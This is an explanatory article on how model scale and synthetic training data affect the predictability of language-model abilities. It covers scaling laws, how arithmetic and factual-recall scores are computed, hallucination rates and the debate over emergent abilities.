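# How scale and synthetic training data change the predictability of language model capabilities

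## Scaling, synthetic data and what it means to predict an ability

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the words so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it and repeats the process. Developers can fairly dependably make these models better at arithmetic and factual questions by building them larger or by training them on text that programs or other models wrote. It is less clear how well anyone can predict what a particular model will be able to do, and whether these two methods make prediction harder. Much of the dispute is about one formula and the few quantities that go into it.

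### Size, data, compute and loss

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the components that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Models process text as tokens, which are often fragments of words or groups of digits, and D is the number of tokens in the training run.

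During training, the model goes through a huge body of text and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. The loss on one token is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

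Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. A good approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan et al., 2020). *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, explains the factor of 6. Running a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4N, because the program has to trace the error back to both the parameters and the inputs of each layer.

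So a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, according to Bengio and colleagues, which is more than 800,000 times as much. (The rule leaves out some of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, a small share of the total unless the texts are very long.)

### The standard scaling law

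Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as size, data and compute grow. The version that most researchers now use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

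E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since no one can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The constants E, A, B, a and b are fitted to data, and their values are specific to the kind of text and the kind of model.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated new constants from the same experiments (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478, b = 0.3658). With these, the example model's loss is 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36, or about 2.53, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8% for the correct token. Making the model ten times larger and training it on the same text lowers the loss to 2.33. Using ten times as much text as well lowers the loss to 2.13, but takes a hundred times the original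 compute. Each doubling of model size reduces the second term by about a fifth, so the gains get steadily smaller, and no amount of scaling brings the loss below 1.82.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their curves against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The fits implied that the same compute would have achieved a lower loss with a much smaller model and much more text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation, though it was about four times larger than any model used to fit the curves. The popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a small model on far more text than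 the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

However, the formula is sensitive to small errors in its constants. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated them because the published values were inaccurate. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the third term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The published constants implied an ideal of around 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones agree with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

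A curve that fits past runs well can also forecast badly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula fitted the full set of Hoffmann's runs well, but when it was fitted to only the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones got worse as the gap in compute widened. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) traced much of the trouble with small models to tuning, the choice of settings such as the step size of each parameter update. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but with 256 they got an accurate one from models of only 4 to 34 million parameters.

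Still, loss is about the most predictable property of a language model. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) predicted the loss of a 22-billion-parameter model to within 1.1% from runs with at most one thirty-third of its compute. They used a version of the law with an added term for synthetic text.

### Kinds of synthetic data

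Synthetic data is training text that a program or a language model produced. Roberts and colleagues use the term more narrowly, only for text that language models write, and count the output of ordinary programs as "natural". The broader sense is more useful for arithmetic, where ordinary programs supply much of the training material.

A program that generates synthetic training data can be a few lines long. For example, it can draw two random numbers, add them, print the problem and its answer as a line of text, and repeat this a million times. The answers are correct because the program computes them, and the developer decides how long the numbers are and how often each type of problem appears.

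A language model can instead write whole documents from scratch. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made "textbooks" by taking keywords from web pages and asking a 7-billion-parameter model to write chapters on those topics, with definitions, worked examples and exercises. The facts in these chapters come from the generating model, so they can include its errors. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of Phi, a series of models trained heavily on textbook-style data, warned of weak factual grounding.

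To produce a rewrite, a model is given a real document and asked to change only its form. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had models turn web pages into tables, lists of frequently asked questions, step-by-step tutorials and mathematical word problems with solutions. The facts should all come from the source, but the model can add information from its own training, so the line between rewriting and writing from scratch isn't perfectly sharp.

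Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models on various data mixtures and found that the type of synthetic data affected the result. Training on synthetic textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than training on ordinary web text, while training on synthetic rewrites alone did roughly as well as web text but no better. Both types did better when mixed with natural text.

The model that generates synthetic data is often stronger than the one trained on it. Training on the stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation, passes some of its ability to the weaker one. But a developer can also train a model on its own output, or on that of an equal. Roberts and colleagues trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text, had it rewrite that text, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and the rewrites. The known worry about this practice is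 model collapse, a decline in quality and variety when models learn from model output over repeated rounds. Kang and colleagues tested a single round and saw signs of collapse with synthetic textbooks but none with rewrites.

Developers train on synthetic data mostly because they are running short of good human text. Roberts and colleagues note that the compute available for training has grown much faster than the supply of high-quality natural text. Format also matters, because a model may learn a fact better from a page of questions and answers than from the rambling article it came from. Niklaus and colleagues found that, for most kinds of rewriting, generators larger than about 1 billion parameters gave no consistent benefit, so cost is less of an obstacle than one might expect.

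Synthetic datasets can now run to trillions of tokens. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large model, around 6.5 trillion of them rewrites of web text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of 20 trillion that included this synthetic data. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, the technical document released with the model, lists synthetic data from other models among its training sources but gives no amounts.

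### From predicting loss to predicting abilities

People want to know whether a model can add or knows when a treaty was signed. A forecast of its loss, which is an average over all text, doesn't directly answer such questions. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic examined this gap in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that large models combine a highly predictable loss with specific abilities that nobody can predict ahead of time.

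Their best-known example is addition with three-digit numbers in GPT-3, a family of models from OpenAI. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. In their second example, Gopher models with up to 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In the third, Google's models for writing programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size doubled.

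An ability can jump suddenly even when the loss falls smoothly, because the loss is an average over everything a model might be asked to continue. Any single task is a tiny part of that, so it can change quickly while the average barely moves. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a given day. This explains why jumps are possible, but not which tasks will jump or at what model size. They wrote, "It is not clear when or why this happens." They also held that larger models tend to be harder to characterise than smaller ones, and supported this more with examples than with a measurement.

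That was the view in early 2022, when the evidence came from models trained almost entirely on text that people wrote. The models also came in a few widely spaced sizes. The GPT-3 family had nothing between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a steady improvement across that range would have looked much the same on a graph as a sudden jump. Researchers have since argued at length over these "emergent" abilities and still disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are, according to Bengio and colleagues.

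Part of the confusion is that "predictable" covers at least three different things.

One kind of prediction extrapolates from small models to a larger one. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their results and uses it to predict the result for a model that doesn't exist yet. Scaling laws predict loss this way, but a forecaster who used the method on GPT-3's addition scores would have been wrong. Individual tasks are much harder to predict than loss. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

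Another kind of prediction uses an existing model's scores on tested tasks to predict what it can do on untested ones. Ganguli and colleagues ran an experiment to show how much a model can do that its test scores don't show. They gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants and asked whether each would reoffend, though they think nobody should use such models for this. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk score built for that purpose. It also shared the racial bias of COMPAS. Nobody had set out to give the model this ability, and no standard test would have found it.

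One regularity helps with this second kind of prediction. Lourie and colleagues describe evidence that two models with equal loss have roughly equal abilities, even when they differ in size or design, as long as both learned from the same data. Synthetic data breaks that condition. If one developer adds a few hundred billion tokens of worked sums and another doesn't, their models can have the same loss on ordinary text and still differ greatly at arithmetic.

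The last kind of prediction is from one setting to another. The task stays the same, but something else changes, such as the wording, the length of the problem, the format of the answer, or whether the model may use a calculator. Bengio and colleagues note that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A test without that prompt would have badly understated what the same model could do. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on pre-release tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

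A model can be easy to predict in one of these senses and hard to predict in another. A developer might predict the next model's score on three-digit addition to within a point and still not know whether the model can multiply, or whether it can add thirty-digit numbers or numbers that appear in a word problem.

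## How arithmetic and factual recall are scored

A program turns a language model's token probabilities into a test score in several steps, each of which loses information. It picks tokens to produce text, finds the answer in the text, compares it with an answer key, records a mark and averages the marks. The text doesn't show whether the model gave a chosen token a probability of 51% or 99%. A near miss usually gets the same mark as nonsense. The average doesn't show which questions the model got right, so two models can both score 60% by answering quite different questions correctly.

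The method used to find an answer and compare it with the key can change the result. A model might write "8423", "8,423" or "The sum is 8423", and a strict comparison of characters would reject two of the three. Testers therefore often have a second language model judge whether an answer matches the key, so the score also depends on that grader. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, corrected the keys for two questions in a test of recall from long documents and updated the grader. Scores from before and after these changes aren't directly comparable, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026).

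### One wrong sum, several scores

Suppose a model has to add 4,827 and 3,596. The answer is 8,423, but the model drops a digit and writes 823.

Exact match counts an answer as right only if all of it is right, so an answer with one wrong digit scores 0. Arithmetic is usually scored this way, which is sensible for most purposes because a single wrong digit makes a result such as an invoice total wrong.

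Per-digit accuracy is the share of digits that are correct in their positions. Here it depends on whether the tester aligns the numbers from the left or the right. Aligned from the left, only the 8 matches, so the score is 25%. Aligned from the right, the 3 and the 2 match, so the score is 50%.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the answer into the key. Inserting a 4 is enough here, so the distance is 1. That is 25% of the key's four digits, so the similarity is 75%. Depending on the scoring method, the same answer scores 0, 25, 50 or 75%.

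If the model had instead failed to carry into the hundreds column, it would have written 8,323. Exact match would still be 0 and edit distance still 1, but per-digit accuracy would be 75% whether the digits were aligned from the left or the right. None of these measures accounts for the size of the numerical error, although 8,323 is off by 100 and 823 by 7,600.

Partial credit gives a developer more information about a model that is partway to learning addition, but it also flatters weak models. Random digits match about 10% of the time, whereas a random four-digit answer is almost never an exact match. (Some researchers argue that exact match makes gradual gains look sudden, which is much of the reason for interest in the gentler measures.)

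### Wrong answers and refusals

A model can also decline to answer a factual question. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, has three grades. An answer is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even if it is hedged. Otherwise the grade is "not attempted". If a question asks when a treaty was signed and the reference answer is 1848, "I think it was 1846" is incorrect and "I'm not sure" is not attempted.

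Plain accuracy gives no credit for either a wrong answer or a refusal, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. One remedy is to give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a refusal, and to subtract a penalty *k* for a wrong answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) credit this remedy to Wei and colleagues.

Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. Suppose that on 100 questions, model A gets 45 right and 50 wrong and declines 5, while model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong and declines 50. With a penalty of *k* points per wrong answer, their totals are 45 − 50*k* and 40 − 10*k*. With no penalty, A wins by 5 points. With a penalty of 1, A has −5 points and B has 30. The two tie at *k* = 1/8, and B leads at any larger penalty.

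The choice of penalty *k* sets how sure a model should be before it answers. If its chance of being right is *q*, answering earns *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points on average, which is positive only when *q* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. No value of *k* is neutral. Even a penalty of zero is a choice to score wrong answers the same as no answer, which may be fine for a pub quiz but not for questions about drug doses.

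### The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience, which uses a penalty of 1. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, each with a short, exact answer. The model has no search engine or documents and is told to answer only if it is confident. Another language model gives each response one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

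With *c* correct, *m* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, the three main measures are:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+m+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{m+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+m+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. So a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the model's answers are false.

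Two models with equal accuracy can score very differently on this measure. Suppose two models each answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 60, the first gives 6 wrong answers and declines 54 times, while the second gives 54 wrong answers and declines 6 times. Their hallucination rates are 10% and 90%, and their net scores are 34 and −14.

Jackson and colleagues reported a similar result when the test came out. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with a lower accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

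Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it because the firm removed questions that had become too easy. The results in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), except those for Claude Fable 5.2, which come from the leaderboard in the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. "High" and "max" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones using the formulas above.

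| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 67 | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 2% |

OpenAI's newest models also guess often. At max effort, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

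Opus 5.5 gets more questions right than Carbon but has a lower net score because it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Fable 5.2 leads Carbon by 13 points on net score, but that lead also depends on the formula. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis weights accuracy at 10% and one minus the hallucination rate at 5% (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). With those weights, Fable 5.2 and Carbon score about the same.

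The hallucination rate is also easy to misread on its own, because its denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly, shrinks as a model learns more. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and 8 wrong has a rate of 80%, while one that gets 20 right and 16 wrong has a rate of 20%, despite giving twice as many wrong answers. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. In September 2026, the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* showed that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the older version of the test, at 1%.

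Forecasts probably need to treat the two parts of the score separately. Accuracy depends on what a model has learned, while the rate also depends on how readily it declines to answer, which developers can change in training. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on the older version, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate can also change with a single model's settings. On the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. A curve fitted to model size would be unlikely to predict changes like these.

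### Inside a multiple-choice score

Many tests list the possible answers to avoid grading free text. Testers often compute the model's probability for each option as a continuation of the question and take the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write anything.

Accuracy on such tests is much harder to predict than loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) traced part of the difficulty to the scoring itself. They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of models, including Pythia, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and Cerebras-GPT, with seven sizes from 111 million to 13 billion. For several families, they also used copies of the models saved partway through training.

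For each question, they measured how closely the score followed training compute within a model family. They used three kinds of correlation. The figures below are rank correlations, which are 1 if the score rises with every increase in compute and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

The calculation starts with the logarithm of the right answer's probability among everything the model could have written. This logarithm is the loss with its sign reversed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at this stage. Converting the logarithm back into a probability does not change a rank correlation, because the models stay in the same order.

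Next, the tester ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

$$\text{share of the right option} = \frac{P(\text{right option})}{\text{sum of } P \text{ over all listed options}}$$

Here Schaeffer and colleagues found the big drop. Only 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75.

Finally, the model gets 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the average of these marks. This step weakened the correlation further. The researchers also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the shares and so keeps more detail than a mark of 0 or 1. It weakened the correlation only slightly more, but it couldn't restore what the rescaling had lost. The other benchmarks showed much the same pattern. Depending on the type of correlation, the measures came out in the expected order in at least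 82% to 90% of the combinations the researchers checked.

The wrong options cause this. They don't affect the loss for the right answer, but they affect every later step. The invented example below has one question with four options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Probabilities of the other two options | 0.04 and 0.03 | 0.04 and 0.02 |
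| Loss on the right option | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Right option's share of the listed options | 40% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The right option's probability doubles, so the loss on it falls. Its share of the probability given to all the options stays the same, because that total also doubles, from 0.25 to 0.50. The score on the question drops from 1 to 0 because one wrong option's probability tripled and overtook the right one's. If this happens on enough questions, accuracy over the whole test falls while the loss improves.

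Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude. They argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a test, because the score on each question depends on whether any wrong option is more probable than the right one. Forecasting accuracy would mean forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options on each question too, and they leave open whether anyone can do that.

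This finding has limits. The correlations are for single questions, which are noisier than whole tests, and the paper cites earlier work in which averages over dozens of benchmarks gave clearer trends. No model in the study had more than 13 billion parameters. Developers of the strongest models also rely less on multiple choice now, and none of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' current index uses it. Still, written answers can have the same problem. If a model writes a number one digit at a time and the most probable token is always chosen, it gets a digit right only when the correct digit is more probable than each of the other nine, and the digit that results from a forgotten carry is a plausible wrong option.

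### How many questions it takes to see a two-point gain

Even with perfect grading, a score contains some luck, because the questions are only a sample of those that the testers could have asked. If a model would get a fraction *q* right in the long run, its score on *n* questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

If *q* is one half and the test has 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the score will be within roughly 3 points of the true value about 95% of the time.

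Suppose one model's true accuracy is 50% and its successor's is 52%. By the usual convention, a test is large enough if it has an 80% chance of detecting the gain and only a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equally good. If the two models answer different questions, each needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.52 \times 0.48}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

questions. Scores vary less near the top of the scale, so a gain from 90% to 92% takes only about 3,200.

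Far fewer questions are needed if both models answer the same ones, because then only the questions on which they differ matter. If only the new model is right on 6% of the questions and only the old model is right on 4%, about 1,950 questions are enough. If those shares are 11% and 9%, about 3,900 are needed.

By this standard, AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions are about the right order of magnitude. Some well-known tests are far too small. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, and the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems. Each AIME problem is therefore worth 3.3 percentage points, so a two-point gain can't show up in a single run. Arithmetic tests are easier to enlarge, because a short program can generate 10,000 new sums with correct answers in moments, while every factual question needs a checked source.

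Testers can also run the same questions several times and average the scores. This reduces the variation between runs, which arises because programs usually pick tokens partly at random. Epoch AI, a research group, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. In the long-document test, Artificial Analysis went from 10 runs per question to 25, and the average 95% interval narrowed from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. More runs alone should have narrowed it to about ±3.0, so the corrected keys and the new grader may also have helped. Repeated runs can't replace additional questions, though, because 16 runs of GPQA Diamond give a precise score on its 198 questions but leave it uncertain how the model would do on another 198.

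These calculations don't account for differences in how people run a test. Epoch AI found that its own scores sometimes differ from those that others report, which it attributes to evaluation settings. Organisations often don't publish the prompt they used or the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, so outsiders can't easily trace the cause. A different prompt may fully explain a two-point difference between two organisations' scores, however many questions they asked.

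## Gradual gains or sudden jumps in arithmetic as models grow

Much of the argument about sudden jumps began with GPT-3's scores on simple arithmetic problems, which OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI scored the answers by exact match, and researchers still disagree about how much of the jump in scores is due to that choice.

### GPT-3's scores at each size

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested eight GPT-3 models on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. The models had no special training in arithmetic. Each prompt showed them up to 50 solved examples and then asked a plain question, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" These are the scores for addition with 50 examples:

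| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

Subtraction followed a similar pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit problems, while the largest model solved 98.9% of those and 94.2% of the three-digit ones. The largest model got only 25–26% of four-digit sums and differences right and 9–10% of five-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model scored under 10% on everything except two-digit addition and subtraction.

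The largest model's advantage in arithmetic probably doesn't come simply from having memorised more sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit test problems, written in two common ways, and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's wrong answers were also often missing a carry, which suggests it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer.

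The model size at which the jump occurs depends on how many solved examples the prompt includes. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15% with no examples, 73% with one and 56% with 50. So the jump comes between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters with one example, and between 13 and 175 billion with none.

### The definition of an emergent ability

The usual name for this pattern comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some threshold of size or compute and then climbs well above chance. Someone who extended the flat part of the curve would predict that the next model will fail too.

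Their main arithmetic example is a test that combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA models improved only at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations, roughly five times as much of both. Wei and colleagues stress that such thresholds aren't fixed and better training data could lower them. Training LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition helped only those with at least 40 million parameters, a far lower threshold than in the other examples.

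Wei and colleagues recognised that exact-match scoring might hide steady improvement. They thought this could only partly explain the sudden jumps, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer right. On six of their tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answers. The loss improved with size even among smaller models whose scores stayed near chance, but it didn't predict the size at which scores would start to rise.

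### How exact match can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), developed the point about exact match into a rival explanation. Suppose that an answer has *n* digits and that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, regardless of how it does on the others. Then

$$\text{exact match} = p^{\,n} \qquad \text{average number of wrong digits} = n(1-p)$$

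For a ten-digit answer, this gives:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Exact match | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* digits of an answer right with probability *p*ⁿ. When *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.99, an increase of less than a quarter, exact match on a ten-digit answer rises more than eightfold. The loss per digit is −ln *p*, so exact match equals *e* to the power of −*n* times the loss. A steady fall in loss therefore produces a steeper rise in exact match for longer answers.

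Progress is almost invisible when *p* is low. If *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the model has learned a lot, but its expected number of correct answers on a test of 2,000 ten-digit problems rises only from about zero to about two.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs in two ways. Accuracy jumped under exact match when answers had four or five digits, but improved steadily under edit distance, counted in tokens instead of characters. The researchers also generated extra problems to measure very low scores more precisely, and found that even the smallest model beat chance. Some of the zeros in earlier work may have come from tests with too few problems.

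They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice scoring, though it would help to know what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two scores. In a third set of experiments, they created jumps on purpose. Image classifiers improved steadily with size, but a sharp rise appeared when a network got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

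This shows that a score can make gradual gains look like a jump, and that it probably did so in GPT-3's arithmetic. It doesn't show that every jump has this cause, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. Their evidence that arithmetic improves smoothly is also limited, because it comes from four models, none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

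They acknowledge that digits aren't really independent, and GPT-3's published scores show how far off the simple formula can be. The answer to a three-digit addition has about three and a half digits on average, so a score of 80% implies a per-digit accuracy *p* of about 0.94. With the same *p*, the model would get about 76% of four-digit additions and 71% of five-digit ones right, but it got about 26% and under 10%. Each digit must therefore have been harder to get right in longer sums. The argument about model size can still hold, because it compares models on problems of the same length, but *p* measured on short sums can't be used to predict accuracy on long ones.

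*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found a similar limit in stronger models. Its formula for how accuracy falls as numbers get longer fitted the addition scores of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. The formula did fit Pro when the prompt made the model follow one fixed digit-by-digit procedure, probably because Pro otherwise uses different methods for numbers of different lengths.

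### Thresholds that remain under other scores

Less strict scoring seems to remove some jumps but not others. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and Lourie and colleagues both reach this conclusion. One of the main pieces of evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who compared models by loss instead of size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*.

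"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports results for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. Copies of each model, saved about every 43 billion tokens, were tested on 12 datasets. On eight of them, including the factual questions in TriviaQA, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were GSM8K, a set of school math word problems; its Chinese translation; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; and C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam.

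All three models followed the same curve despite their different sizes. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on all four harder datasets.

To check whether the scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the two exams with the probability that the model gave to the right option. This probability can rise gradually, but it still improved only after the loss had passed a threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve earlier, but they argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the model was getting better at the task. For example, with four options, a model that always gives 100% probability to a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it is also no better than chance at picking the right answer.

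So exact-match scoring can't be the whole explanation. However, Du and colleagues checked this only on the multiple-choice exams, where competition from wrong options can cause its own irregularities. They didn't check it on GSM8K, where a solution takes several steps and one mistake can ruin the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument should apply most strongly there, so the flat stretch on GSM8K may still be partly due to scoring.

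Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This makes the timing of some jumps easier to predict. If a developer knows that an ability starts to appear at a loss of 2.2, they can use a scaling law to estimate roughly how much compute is needed to reach that loss. But the developer can find that threshold only by training a model that passes it, and the threshold is specific to the training text and how it is divided into tokens.

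### Luck in training

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from chance. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and, usually, the random order of its training text. Two training runs that differ only in their seed produce different models, and on some tasks those models perform very differently.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of several small sizes, with 200 different seeds for each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. Writing the answers backwards from the units, the order in which people work out carries, made this easier, as did markers showing which digits belonged together.

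At the smallest size, every model failed at 40 digits. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group. As size increased further, the share of successful runs, which Zhao and colleagues defined as those scoring above 20%, rose gradually. The average score of the successful runs also rose gradually, but the most common score jumped suddenly.

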